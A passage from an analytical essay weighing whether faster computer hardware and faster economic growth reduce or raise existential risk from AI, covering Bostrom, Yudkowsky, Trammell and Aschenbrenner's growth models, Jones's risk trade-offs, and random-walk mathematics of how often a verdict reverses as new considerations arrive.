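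This argument assumes a lot, as two comments under the notes show. One is that an AI could destroy its makers and then never spread into space. The other is that the known dangers don't look nearly deadly enough to stop almost every civilisation, which suggests that the filter is behind us, perhaps at the origin of life. An empty sky is compatible with a filter behind us or ahead of us, so a person's verdict on this rung depends mostly on the risks they assumed at the start.

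### Visible clusters, scarce chips and automated research

Training a leading AI today requires a data centre that is hard to hide, which gives governments something to inspect. In a 2023 statement, OpenAI called for governments to have insight into training runs above a certain scale. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom imagines the United States and China temporarily suspending large training runs, with inspectors checking that the biggest AI centres are idle. More efficient hardware and algorithms would gradually take this opportunity away. If a dangerous system needs 100,000 chips now, and hardware and algorithms each double in efficiency every two years, it will need about 98 of the newest chips in ten years.

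This adds another reason for slower hardware, though a limited one, because better algorithms alone would bring the number down to about 3,100 even if hardware stopped improving. A supporter of faster hardware might reply that building more large data centres puts more computing power where inspectors can see it. That is a reason to build more data centres, not to improve chips faster. A country could have many large data centres and slow progress in chips, which would probably suit an inspector best.

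So far the argument has left out how AI researchers would respond to slower hardware. If chips are scarce, researchers have more reason to find algorithms that use fewer of them. This weakens the case for slowing hardware, because better algorithms could make up for the missing chips. In the earlier example with twenty doublings, hardware slowed from one doubling every two years to one every three. For AI to arrive on the original date anyway, algorithms would have to improve a third faster. Each copy of the AI would then need about a tenth as much hardware, but the world would also have about a tenth as much, so the slowdown would neither reduce the overhang nor allow more time to prepare.

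The premise is that a chip shortage speeds up the search for better algorithms more than it slows it down. A shortage might motivate researchers, but it might also limit their experiments, since they need chips to test their ideas. And companies with plenty of chips still save money by using them efficiently. The two effects of a shortage probably don't cancel exactly, but it's hard to say which is larger.

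Automated research could also make the pace of hardware matter less. If AI systems can do AI research, they might find better algorithms while running on existing chips. OpenAI's statement treats AI that speeds up its own progress as a special case that might cause major changes surprisingly quickly. Once that process was under way, next year's chips might hardly affect the outcome, and this too would undercut Bostrom's reasons.

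The best reply comes from Sandberg, who thinks software is slow because AI progress runs into serial bottlenecks, steps that have to happen one after another. Ten thousand people working for a year probably can't match a thousand people working for ten years, because nobody can design the next experiment until the last one has finished. The same might be true of ten thousand copies of an AI. And if the experiments are large training runs, the researchers still need hardware, however fast they think.

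If either of these undercutting arguments succeeded completely, the verdict would again be in favor of faster hardware. Without an effect on AI to consider, only the benefit to science, medicine and everything else would remain, just as the voter who lost her reason to vote was left with only the value of her hour.

### Evidence on hardware and algorithms

In 2010, Sandberg thought the link between hardware and AI performance was weak in many fields. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. Better software often seemed to improve performance more than better hardware did. This evidence made a large accidental overhang a serious possibility, because people appeared to have much more computing power than they knew how to use.

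Developers now behave as though computing power limits their progress, signing deals worth a trillion dollars to get more of it. This makes it less likely that AI will arrive when there is already a large stock of hardware that nobody had thought to use for it, and more likely that faster hardware would bring AI sooner. But the spending is evidence of what investors expect, and doesn't show how much of the progress comes from chips and how much from algorithms. A better algorithm might still let a company that is short of chips manage with far fewer.

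Electricity can be a bottleneck as well as chips. SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, reports that one American data centre planned for Oracle has slipped to 2029 for lack of a gas pipeline. Where electricity is the limit, a cheaper chip doesn't help unless it also does more computation per watt. The firm Sightline Climate estimated that only about 5 of the 12 gigawatts of data-centre capacity expected in the United States in 2026 were under construction, but SemiAnalysis thinks the 12-gigawatt figure is wrong by multiples. Outsiders can evidently see large data centres well enough to estimate their capacity, but a disagreement of that size suggests that a treaty would need inspectors.

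The evidence on skill supports Bostrom less than it first appears to. Yudkowsky and Soares describe modern AIs as "grown rather than crafted", and say nobody is close to knowing how to grow one that reliably cares about what its designers want. This supports his fear that people could build AI without understanding it, but it doesn't show that scarcer hardware would have made them understand it better. The sums involved also count against his worry that plentiful hardware favours small projects, at least for the first system of a given ability. Cheaper chips could still help small projects copy that system later.

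| Consideration | Kind | Pace it favours | Effect of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| General benefits | Opening reason | Faster | Strong for past progress |
| Earlier AI | New scale | Slower | Strengthened by spending on computing power |
| Less skill needed | Adds to the same side | Slower | Strengthened on poor understanding, not on scarcity as a cure |
| Hardware overhang | Adds to the same side | Slower | Weakened for idle hardware, but not for hardware freed after training |
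| Other dangers | Outweighing | Faster | None that settles the size of the risks |
| Visible clusters | Outweighing | Slower | Strengthened while training needs large sites |
| Scarcity spurs algorithms | Undercutting | Neither | Unsettled by figures on spending |
| Automated research | Undercutting | Neither | Depends on how much hardware the experiments need |

If the action being judged stays the same, the ladder has fewer reversals than its eight considerations might suggest. Three in a row favour slower hardware, and the overhang looks like a reversal only when the question changes to the pace of AI research. The evidence favouring slower hardware has grown somewhat since 2014. But the consideration about other dangers could still reverse the verdict, and data on chips can't show how likely humanity is to destroy itself by other means.

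### Bostrom's 2026 paper on timing

Bostrom's recent work appears to point the other way. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. People alive now have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would hold their death rates at those of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice were to launch it now or never, launching would raise their life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 97%.

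When waiting makes the launch safer, he gives a formula for the best delay in years:

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p* is the risk of catastrophe if the launch happened today, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces that risk, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the formula gives a negative number, the best delay is zero. With an initial risk of 20%, safety work that removes 5% of the remaining risk each year isn't worth waiting for. Work that removes 10% a year justifies a delay of about eight months, 20% a delay of 3.2 years, and 90% a delay of only 1.3 years, because by then most of the danger has gone.

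A later model by Bostrom separates the time until the technology exists from a deliberate pause before its full use. He expects a burst of progress in safety once researchers have the real system to study, so in many of his scenarios it is best to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years. He calls this policy "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He notes that limits on chip exports and taxes on data centres would probably slow AI, so it would be useful to know whether slowing it is desirable. Under his assumptions, faster hardware often looks good.

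*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* uses a different standard of value from Bostrom's 2014 verdict, so its conclusion isn't another rung. The paper counts only the interests of people who already exist, while the 2014 verdict gave great weight to everyone who might live later. The reading-group notes already included the point that concern for existing people favours speed. In a preface to the paper, Bostrom says he originally planned to analyse the impersonal standard too, and warns that finding the best timeline all things considered would mean taking other important factors into account. In what appears to be his reply to a reader in the paper's discussion, he adds that he wouldn't argue that its standard is the correct one. His old verdict on hardware may therefore still stand.

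In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. But Bostrom says his models don't imply any particular policy, since nobody has full control over the timing.

Even for people who care only about the living, Bostrom's slogan does not directly imply a preference for faster hardware. In some of his scenarios, reaching the technology sooner is worthwhile because a pause follows, but better chips would bring the date forward whether or not anyone then paused. A leading developer can pause alone only until its rivals catch up, and Bostrom puts the current lead at a few months.

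## The ladder on faster economic growth

In his 2014 talk, Bostrom offered a best guess about hardware but not about economic growth, which he found "very difficult to tell the sign of". He imagined a secretary in Oxford's computer science department who sets up a mailing list so that colleagues no longer have to type every address. The list costs almost nothing and saves everyone a little time. But apart from a tiny effect on growth, its main effect might be to speed up AI research, in which case the secretary may have made the world worse.

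The question here is whether faster growth of the world economy, together with the technology it brings, is good by the same impersonal standard of value. Whether anyone should try to cause a recession is a separate question, and almost nobody in this debate thinks anyone should.

### Growth brings everything sooner

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, asked whether a world growing at 1% a year has better prospects than one growing at 4%. FAI is "friendly AI", meaning powerful AI whose goals are good for people. The usual answer is that the faster-growing world does better, partly because its people are more comfortable. Commenters on the post gave other reasons. One expected a slowdown to make voters more willing to gamble on risky technology and less willing to cooperate or to fund cautious dissenters. Another wanted AI to arrive in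 a society with high trust and little scarcity. The first rung is therefore that growth makes people richer, more cooperative and more patient.

Yudkowsky grew up believing that growth was good, and he still thought this was an excellent approximation if the future was one of steady progress. He reversed the verdict because he expected the outcome to depend on whether friendly or unfriendly AI came first. He wrote that growth "speeds up time", and he wanted more time for safety research. He would rather have unfriendly AI due in 2055 than in 2035.

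But if growth speeds up everything equally, safety researchers get as much done before 2035 as they would otherwise have done before 2055. *The basic argument*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the more general point that growth brings forward both man-made dangers and their solutions, so it usually seems to leave the odds of disaster unchanged. This is an undercutting rung because it removes Yudkowsky's reason for slower growth, leaving only the benefits of prosperity.

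The effect of growth then depends on which kind of work it speeds up more. Yudkowsky thought it would speed up AI development more. In his view, safety research consists largely of insights that build on one another, so extra people can't shorten it much, whereas developers can assemble an unfriendly AI from many pieces made in parallel. Suppose that safety research needs 12 years of sequential steps and 12 years of work that more people could share, while AI development needs 4 years of sequential steps and 24 years of shareable work. With today's staff, safety research takes 24 years and AI development 28, so safety is ready first. If faster growth doubles the staff on both, the shareable parts take half as long. Safety research then takes 18 years and AI development 16, so AI is ready first.

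Yudkowsky used the same premise against several replies. A richer world would have more money and geniuses for safety research, but it would also have more of both for AI, where he thought they would make more difference.

His readers questioned the premise. One pointed out that institutions such as peer review already let many people share work that looks sequential. Another suspected that more money would barely help chip research, which already had plenty, but that even small sums would help safety research, which had very little. If that is right, growth could favour safety even if safety work has more sequential steps.

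A commenter, apparently the AI researcher Paul Christiano, made a broader objection. He wrote that Yudkowsky's argument needed a very long list of claims to be true, none of which deserved a probability above one half, so he gave the whole list less than 1%. Yudkowsky replied that anyone can make an event look impossible by breaking one route to it into many steps and leaving out the other routes. He also thought that some of the probabilities should be about 90%. For seven independent claims, raising each probability from one half to 90% raises the joint probability from 0.8% to 48%.

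So the two men could agree on every step of the argument and still differ sixtyfold on how much it should count. But if this is the only way growth affects humanity's survival, even a 1% chance that it does harm counts against growth. The verdict reverses only if growth also improves the odds of survival in some other way.

### Time spent in danger

Bostrom's talk compares such a route to the flight of a rocket, which is stable on the launch pad and in space but not in between. He thinks humanity is now in mid-air. Saving fuel would only let the rocket hover a little longer, so it may be better to burn more and reach escape velocity. Bostrom adds that he isn't recommending fossil fuels, and that people might want more wisdom and cooperation before they get certain technologies.

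The image fits one kind of danger better than another. State risk is the danger per year of being at a given level of technology. Living with nuclear weapons is an example, because each further year brings another chance of war. Transition risk, or step risk, is the danger of moving to the next level, for example by running an experiment nobody has run before. Anyone facing state risk wants to get through it quickly, but with transition risk, speed may make no difference or may make things worse.

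Suppose humanity needs 100 years at its present pace to reach a safe level of technology, and the risk of extinction on the way is 0.1% a year. The total risk is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. If growth is twice as fast, the dangerous period lasts 50 years. If the risk is pure state risk, it stays at 0.1% a year, so the total falls to 4.9%. If the danger comes from a fixed series of experiments, twice as many take place each year, so the yearly risk doubles and the total is still 9.5%. If haste also makes each experiment more dangerous, so that the yearly risk grows with the square of the speed, the yearly risk rises to 0.4% and the total rises to 18%.

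| How the yearly risk changes with speed | Half speed, 200 years | Present speed, 100 years | Double speed, 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 18% | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| In proportion to speed | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| With the square of speed | 4.9% | 9.5% | 18% |

Yudkowsky's observation that growth brings danger sooner is true in every row, but by itself it doesn't tell us which row we are in.

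### Why risk might rise and then fall

*Existential Risk and Growth*, by the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), makes the most developed case for growth. It begins with state risk alone and no government policy, so the yearly risk, or hazard rate, depends only on the level of technology. Under these assumptions, faster growth either helps or makes no difference. If the hazard rate falls towards zero fast enough as technology advances, faster growth brings the safe period forward. If it doesn't, a catastrophe will happen eventually however fast the economy grows, so faster growth can't make one more likely.

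Halting growth, by contrast, means that humanity eventually dies out in this setting, because the hazard rate stays constant. At 0.1% a year, humanity has an even chance of lasting about 700 years and less than a 1% chance of lasting 5,000. Going back to the technology of 1924 might lower the hazard rate for a while, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

This argument is only about whether a catastrophe ever happens, not when. A society with a constant hazard rate of 0.1% a year lasts 1,000 years on average. If growth quickly and permanently raised the rate to 1%, the society would last only about 100. It is doomed either way, but growth would end it about 900 years sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that growth can shorten a doomed civilisation's life. That loss hardly matters to someone who thinks we have a decent chance of lasting millions of years,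 but it does matter to someone who thinks we are almost certainly doomed.

The two possibilities also give no reason to expect that the future will be safe. For that, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who can spend money on safety. Their hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ × *A*^α × *x*^β

*A* is the level of technology, measured by the most society could consume, and *x* is the fraction of that maximum it actually consumes. The rest goes to safety, for example monitoring for pandemics or bans on risky products. The exponent α is how steeply technology raises the danger, β is how steeply consuming a smaller fraction lowers it, and δ̄ is a constant.

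The simulation uses α = 1 and β = 2. If technology doubles and people consume everything they can, the hazard rate doubles. If they instead keep consumption where it was, *x* is one half, and the hazard rate is 2 × ¼, or half what it was. Society can therefore become safer without becoming poorer, but only if β is larger than α.

The planner increases safety spending until

*C*^(1−γ) = β × δ × *V*

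where *C* is consumption and *V* is the value of civilisation's future. The left side is the benefit of raising consumption by a small percentage, and the right side is the expected harm from the extra danger. The number γ describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When γ is 1.5, a 1% rise in consumption is worth about 29% less each time consumption doubles. The value of the future doesn't fall, so the two sides can stay equal only if the hazard rate falls.

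In a poor society, the left side is larger than the right even when people consume everything, so the planner spends nothing on safety and the hazard rate rises with technology. Later the planner starts to spend, and the hazard rate falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the idea that pollution rises as a country industrialises and falls once its people can afford clean air.

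They simulate this with technology growing at 2% a year from about 1949. The hazard rate is 0.1% today, peaks in about 25 years and then falls, which gives humanity a 65% chance of long-term survival. They chose the timing of the peak to make the illustration clear, so it isn't a forecast. After the peak, the hazard rate eventually falls by only 0.4% a year, so it takes about 170 years to halve. Less than a tenth of the remaining danger comes before the peak.

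Survival is possible in this model only if γ exceeds 1. At 1 or below, a percentage rise in consumption never loses its value, and the planner never reduces the hazard rate fast enough. Trammell and Aschenbrenner favour values above 1, which match much of the evidence economists have collected.

Faster growth then helps in two ways. People spend less time at each dangerous level of technology, and the prospect of a richer future makes the present planner more careful. In the simulation, even a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises the chance of survival by only about 0.7 percentage points. Lowering the hazard rate by a tenth in every future year would raise it by nearly three points.

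The leap also raises the risk of catastrophe over the next fifteen years from about 1.7% to 2.1%, because people reach the peak sooner. In the forum discussion *Existential risk and economic growth*, a reader of an early draft noticed this pattern and asked why the graphs covered centuries when most people worried about AI look 20 to 100 years ahead. There is no contradiction in the model, since society has to pass through the peak at some point anyway. But this holds only if the dangers are the same whenever people reach them, and they aren't if safety researchers would have used the extra years before a later peak well.

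### When the danger lies in the step

For transition risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner multiply the hazard rate by the speed of technological progress raised to the power ζ. The three rows of the table above correspond to ζ = 0, 1 and 2. Without a planner, faster growth lowers the total risk if ζ is below 1, leaves it unchanged if ζ is 1, and raises it if ζ is above 1.

The cut-off changes if a planner chooses how much to spend on safety. Once society is spending on safety, a brief acceleration lowers the total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1). With β = 2 and γ = 1.5, that is 5, so faster growth would lower the risk even in the squared case. This is because a higher hazard rate leads the planner to spend more, and in this model one safety measure covers every experiment under way. If two experiments happen in different years, society has to cut its consumption in both years to make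 them safe, but if they happen together, it only has to do so once.

That is reasonable for testing waste water for new diseases, which works equally well however many laboratories are operating. As Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out, it is wrong for protective equipment, which every laboratory needs. The more generous cut-off also applies only after safety spending begins, which in their simulation of state risk is about 25 years from now. Until then the cut-off is 1. They regard the complete absence of early spending as an oddity of a simple model, but a world that spends little on safety is probably closer to the stricter cut-off of 1.

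If all the danger lies in the steps, stopping altogether is safest, because nobody then runs the later experiments. Faster growth could still be safer than slower growth, since a society that only slows down eventually runs every experiment.

### Jones on how much risk growth is worth

Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask whether growth raises or lowers the risk. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) assumes that AI-driven growth is dangerous and asks how much danger is worth accepting for it. He supposes that AI raises growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction for each year that people use it. On those numbers, people should keep using it until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption (10% ÷ 1%). In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so the ratio today is roughly six.

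How long the ratio takes to rise from six to ten depends on γ. If γ is 1, the ratio rises by one each time consumption grows by a factor of *e*, so consumption has to grow by a factor of *e*⁴, or about 55. That takes 40 years and carries a one in three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, the ratio is one less than seven times consumption, with today's consumption set to 1. It reaches ten when consumption is only 57% higher, after 4.5 years and a 4% risk. If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, the target ratio is five. The ratio is already six, so people should stop at once for either value of γ.

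Jones acknowledges that he made up the yearly risks. His other model doesn't need them because it calculates the largest one-time risk of extinction that would be worth taking.

| γ | AI raises growth from 2% to 10% | The same, and AI halves the death rate | AI makes consumption infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

When γ is 2 or more, well-being has an upper limit no matter how much people consume, so getting much richer justifies only a small risk of extinction. Longer lives can justify a larger risk, because they are a gain of the same kind as the loss from extinction.

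Caring more about the future sharpens this contrast. With γ at 2, infinite consumption and much less discounting, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't affect the death rate, but rises from 30% to 91% if AI halves it. The 91% figure, which seems to support an enormous gamble on behalf of future generations, comes from comparing a world where AI halves the death rate with one where nobody ever does. If medicine would have halved the death rate a century later without AI, the gamble gains only that century of longer lives. A century is 0.01% of a million-year future, and the acceptable risk would be closer to that than to 91%.

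Other assumptions can lead to even more caution. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find cases in which a person weighing the benefits against the danger would prefer that nobody developed such AI.

Jones's figures don't add a rung about survival, because he weighs consumption against survival instead of asking how growth affects survival. His model also has no state risk, so a world that stops using AI is perfectly safe in it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner criticise earlier work on the trade-off for this assumption in the 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*. If dangerous technology already exists, stopping is also risky.

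The same high γ that makes Jones's society unwilling to gamble for more consumption also makes Trammell and Aschenbrenner's society willing to give up consumption for safety. Someone who finds Jones's cautious figures convincing therefore accepts part of the case for growth. But the case also depends on governments acting on that caution.

### Would governments spend the money?

In the long run of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, the fraction of output that people consume halves about every 58 years. Within roughly 116 years of the peak, the world is giving up three quarters of what it could consume to keep itself safe. People still get richer, but by 0.8% a year instead of 2%. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this leaves out a great deal, such as regulation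 and work that also guards against smaller disasters. Even so, the planner in their model would have to spend far more on safety than any government has.

Some evidence suggests that people buy more safety as they get richer. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes models in which a wealthy society makes a "pivot to safety", and finds them consistent with data that include the use of health services. But health care mostly benefits the patients who buy it, while a country that gives up a dangerous technology bears the whole loss and shares the benefit with everyone.

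Carl Shulman raised a related problem in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. Governments spend money on war and dangerous technology because they fear falling behind or being conquered, and getting richer need not end that fear. He argued that if countries could solve this problem, they could already have low risk and high consumption. I find this the most serious objection to the model, because it removes the link between wealth and safety that makes the hazard rate fall. Growth might even make the rivalry worse by giving every country more to spend on it.

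A government willing to act may also do so too late. Growiec and Prettner warn that if a powerful AI's values are fixed before people realise that rising consumption adds to the risk of extinction, they may underestimate the risk and fail to take measures against it.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could reverse their result. They add that their argument doesn't count against regulating dangerous technology, because in their model growth makes people safer largely by bringing strict regulation sooner.

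### Can money buy safety?

The case also requires β to be larger than α, which means that restraint reduces danger faster than technology increases it. Otherwise, a catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls to nothing. In an earlier version that he wrote alone, Aschenbrenner similarly says that averting an eventual catastrophe may be impossible if a bigger economy adds enough danger and research yields too little.

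According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad criticised that early version on other grounds, objecting that it made consumption the source of the danger when the worst risks plausibly come from technology. In the 2024 version, technology raises the hazard rate directly, but restraint still works by limiting what people make and use. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 3* defends a similar choice by noting that ideas in a report do no direct damage, and that a civilisation could know how to build nuclear weapons and never build any. That argument is fair for weapons but less convincing for research in which a single experiment could cause a catastrophe.

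Yudkowsky's argument about sequential steps applies here. If each insight depends on the one before it, a rich society can spend ten times as much and still have to wait. Extra safety spending would then add little protection when the planner is most willing to pay for it. The exponent β combines many kinds of safety work. Pandemic monitoring probably responds well to money, but work on a theory of how to control a superintelligence may not.

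### Growth is never uniform

All these results concern growth that speeds up every technology in the same proportion. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which only dangerous technology speeds up. At first, it grows with the square root of time, while safety measures follow a fixed schedule that divides the danger by the square of time. If the hazard rate starts at 1% a year, the chance of long-term survival is about 98%. If dangerous technology instead grows with time to the power 1.5 and the safety schedule stays the same, the hazard rate still falls every year, but so slowly that a catastrophe is certain in the end.

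Actual changes in growth always favour some technologies over others. One of Yudkowsky's readers observed that a cold war between the United States and China would slow the world economy but speed up military research. Another thought growth in the poorest countries was safe to welcome because it contributes almost nothing to frontier research. Mosquito nets and faster chips both raise world output, but one could easily be good overall and the other bad. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that supporting vaccines while discouraging pathogen engineering may well reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down everything.

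### From a sign to a speed

The claim has become more modest with each version of the paper. In his early version, Aschenbrenner wrote that even a short period of stagnation could greatly shorten humanity's future. The 2024 version says acceleration typically raises the risk only if policy fails badly or the acceleration is itself dangerous. The 2025 version concludes that the risk-minimising growth rate is typically positive and "may easily be high".

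A simple formula shows why the answer takes this form. Let *s* be the speed of growth, with today's speed as 1. State risk falls as *s* rises, and transition risk, if it grows with the square of speed, rises in proportion to *s*. The sum of the yearly risks on the way to safety is then

*a*/*s* + *b* × *s*

where *a* and *b* are the contributions of state and transition risk at today's speed. The sum is smallest when *s* is the square root of *a*/*b*. If *a* is 0.08 and *b* is 0.02, the safest speed is twice today's, and the total risk falls from 9.5% to 7.7%. If the two numbers are the other way round, the safest speed is half of today's. Both cases start from the same total risk, so knowing how dangerous the present course is doesn't tell us whether to speed up.

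The safest speed is above zero in both cases, because a complete halt would leave people exposed to state risk for ever. But it may still be well below the present speed, in which case braking would reduce the risk. It therefore doesn't follow that caution belongs "in steering and reinforcement, not in braking", as 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, concludes after quoting the 2025 version on why a complete halt isn't safest.

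The formal models settle part of the dispute. Growth brings danger sooner and standing still is also dangerous, whatever the values of *a* and *b*, so neither point is enough to decide the matter. The remaining questions are how large state risk is today, how steeply danger rises with speed, and how far governments and safety researchers would respond. Nobody has good measurements of any of these.

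New considerations can also add a term to the formula. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an AI company facing both kinds of risk, with a step risk that depends on how far its technology advances but not on how fast. With only these two risks, slowing down could only increase the total, because it adds months of state risk. But Gan also includes safety research, which builds up knowledge that makes every later system less dangerous. In his main scenario, development at full speed carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. If the company first puts all its computing power into safety research and then develops its systems at the original pace, the risk is 8%.

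The delay helps only if the safety research works. In Gan's scenario, a company can't both keep its monthly risk below a fixed ceiling and finish no more than a year late if safety research is less than 57% as productive as he assumes. He took his figures from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and notes that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger.

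## What random-walk models say about convergence

Nobody can list the undiscovered considerations about hardware or economic growth, but we can ask what would happen to a verdict if they arrived at random. Suppose each consideration has a size, measured in units of value, and a coin toss decides whether it counts for or against the action. The running total of the considerations found so far is then a random walk, which starts at zero and moves up or down by one consideration's size at each rung. The verdict is the sign of the total, and whether the ladder converges depends on how the sizes change from rung to rung.

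Few writers on strategy seem to have used random-walk models. The nearest attempt is probably *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, a forum post that models a person's credence in an AI catastrophe as a random walk. Unlike a credence, which must stay between 0 and 1, a tally of reasons can grow without limit, so most of what we can say about ladders comes from standard probability theory.

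### Equal sizes

If every consideration has a size of 1, the verdict never settles. The total's typical distance from zero grows to about √*n* after *n* rungs, but the total always comes back and crosses to the other side.

A random walk changes sign less often than most people expect. In *Need some help* (Koenker 2007), an exchange on a statistics mailing list, the questioner couldn't understand why a total driven by coin tosses changed sign far less than half the time. Koenker's reply cites William Feller's probability textbook for the result that the number of sign changes over *n* steps grows with √*n*, not *n*. The expected number is roughly √(*n*/2π) − ½, or about 3.5 in 100 rungs and 12 in 1,000.

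The most likely number of flips is zero (SciPython, *The arcsine law*). In 100 rungs, the chance of no flips is 16%, of one flip 15% and of two flips 14%, and the chances keep falling for higher numbers. In 1,000 rungs, the chance of no flips is only 5%, but zero is still the most likely number.

A long spell without a reversal is therefore weak evidence that the reversals have ended. There is about a one in five chance that the two sides never draw level between the tenth rung and the hundredth. Even after a verdict has survived those ninety considerations, there is a 69% chance that the sides draw level again by the thousandth rung.

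The reason is the arcsine law, which gives the chance that the last tie comes within the first fraction *f* of the rungs as (2/π) × arcsin(√*f*). The last tie is most likely to come near the beginning or end, and least likely in the middle. The share of rungs on which the total is positive follows the same law. Erdös and Kac, in *On the Number of Positive Sums of Independent Random Variables*, showed that the law holds for this share even when the considerations differ in size, as long as they average zero, have the same spread, and have a sum that is close to normally distributed (a bell curve). There is a 41% chance that one of the two verdicts holds on at least nine tenths of the rungs, even though neither side has any lasting advantage.

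In *Safe Leads and Lead Changes in Competitive Team Sports*, Clauset, Kogan and Redner (2015) tested the random-walk model on about 40,000 games in four sports, counting every tie after the start as a lead change. A professional basketball game has about 94 scoring events, for which a simple random walk predicts about 8 lead changes. When they accounted for the scoring team giving up the ball, the prediction rose to about 10. The actual average was 9.4. The time of the last lead change also closely followed the arcsine law. A random walk described the basketball scores well even though the players were skilled, the teams were often unequal and each side was responding to the other. This doesn't show that considerations in a deliberation behave the same way.

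### Shrinking sizes

If the considerations get smaller, how fast they shrink determines whether the reversals end. Bhattacharya, Crane and Johnston (2025), in *Recurrence, transience and anti-concentration of Rademacher random walks*, give the exact condition for considerations with fixed sizes and random signs. If the squares of the sizes have a finite sum, the total converges and the verdict eventually stops flipping; otherwise, it flips forever.

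The sizes are squared because the signs are independent, which makes the variance of the total equal to the sum of the considerations' variances. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so a consideration that is equally likely to be +3 or −3 has a variance of 9. If the sum of the squares is finite, then after enough rungs all the remaining considerations together can be expected to move the total very little.

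Suppose the *n*th consideration has a size of 1/*n*. The squares are 1, ¼, ⅑ and so on, which add up to about 1.64, so the verdict settles. If the size is 1/√*n* instead, the squares are 1, ½, ⅓ and so on. Their sum grows without limit, so the flips never end, even though each new consideration eventually seems negligible. The ten-thousandth is only a hundredth as large as the first. The flips do become rare, since the variance that builds up over the first 100 rungs doesn't double until about the 18,000th.

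Even with sizes of 1/*n*, the reasoner never has a guarantee that her verdict won't be reversed. Although the squares of the sizes have a finite sum, the sizes themselves don't, so a long enough run of considerations on one side could overturn any lead. For a large lead, this is extremely unlikely.

She can do better if each consideration is at most a fixed fraction of the one before. In *Random walk with shrinking steps*, Krapivsky and Redner study the case in which each size is the previous one multiplied by a constant. If the constant is below one half, the first consideration fixes the sign of the total permanently. For example, if the constant is one third and the first consideration has size 1, the sizes of all the later ones add up to only ⅓ + ⅑ + … = ½.

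With a constant of 0.9, the first consideration no longer settles the verdict, but a later point may come when the verdict is guaranteed not to reverse. Everything after the twentieth consideration adds up to about 1.2, so a total above 1.2 at that point can never be reversed. Totals of that size are common, since the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about 2.3. Ana, whose estimates went +8, −5, +3, needed a guarantee of this kind, but it requires knowing that the sizes will keep shrinking. Whether the sizes of real considerations do so depends on how people find them.

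### Growing and uneven sizes

At the other extreme, each consideration might outweigh all the earlier ones combined, as with weights of 1, 2, 4, 8. The total then always has the sign of the latest consideration, so each new one has an even chance of flipping the verdict. A hundred rungs produce about 50 flips instead of 3.5, and a reasoner who has seen the first 99 can predict the verdict after the hundredth no better than chance. A ladder made entirely of new-scale rungs would behave this way.

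Bhattacharya and colleagues prove that if the sizes grow more slowly, roughly in proportion to *n* raised to a power greater than ½, the total eventually leaves any fixed range around zero and never returns. It still changes sign for ever, because it jumps across the range. A reasoner on such a ladder would eventually stop coming close to indifference, but she would keep changing her mind.

Sizes may also vary without any trend, as when each is drawn at random from the same distribution, with positive and negative values equally likely. *Level Crossing Probabilities I* notes that every such walk changes sign infinitely often unless all the sizes are zero. This holds even for heavy-tailed distributions, in which a few values are far larger than the rest. *Changes of Sign of Sums of Random Variables* (Erdos and Hunt, 1953) gives lower and upper bounds on the expected number of flips for any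 continuous distribution of this kind. For 100 rungs, the bounds are about 2 and 7.

The upper limit applies when the sizes are nearly equal. It is twice the 3.5 for exactly equal sizes because ties disappear. Where the total would have reached zero, one side now has a narrow lead, and half the time it is the side that was behind.

The lower limit applies when the tails are so heavy that one consideration usually outweighs all the others combined. The verdict then flips only when a new consideration is the largest so far and favors the opposite side. The hundredth consideration has a one in 100 chance of being the largest so far, and a one in 200 chance of also favoring the opposite side. The expected number of flips is about 2.1 in the first 100 considerations and 3.2 in the first 1,000. Heavy tails therefore make flips rarer, but each flip comes from a consideration much larger than any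 before it.

Erdos and Hunt also use the fact that when the number of considerations doubles, the total of the new ones has the same distribution as the total of the old ones. The new total therefore has a 50% chance of being larger in size than the old total and a 50% chance of opposing it. The verdict changes only if both happen, so the chance that it is different after the doubling is 25%, whether the tails are heavy or light.

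### The chance that the final verdict will differ

A similar calculation works for any share of the considerations, provided that there are many of them and none dominates. The total of those already found and the total of those still to come then each follow a normal distribution centred on zero, and we can treat the two as independent. Call the share of variance found *f*. This is the part of the total spread due to all relevant considerations that comes from the ones already discovered. The chance that the final sign differs from the present one is

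arccos(√*f*)/π

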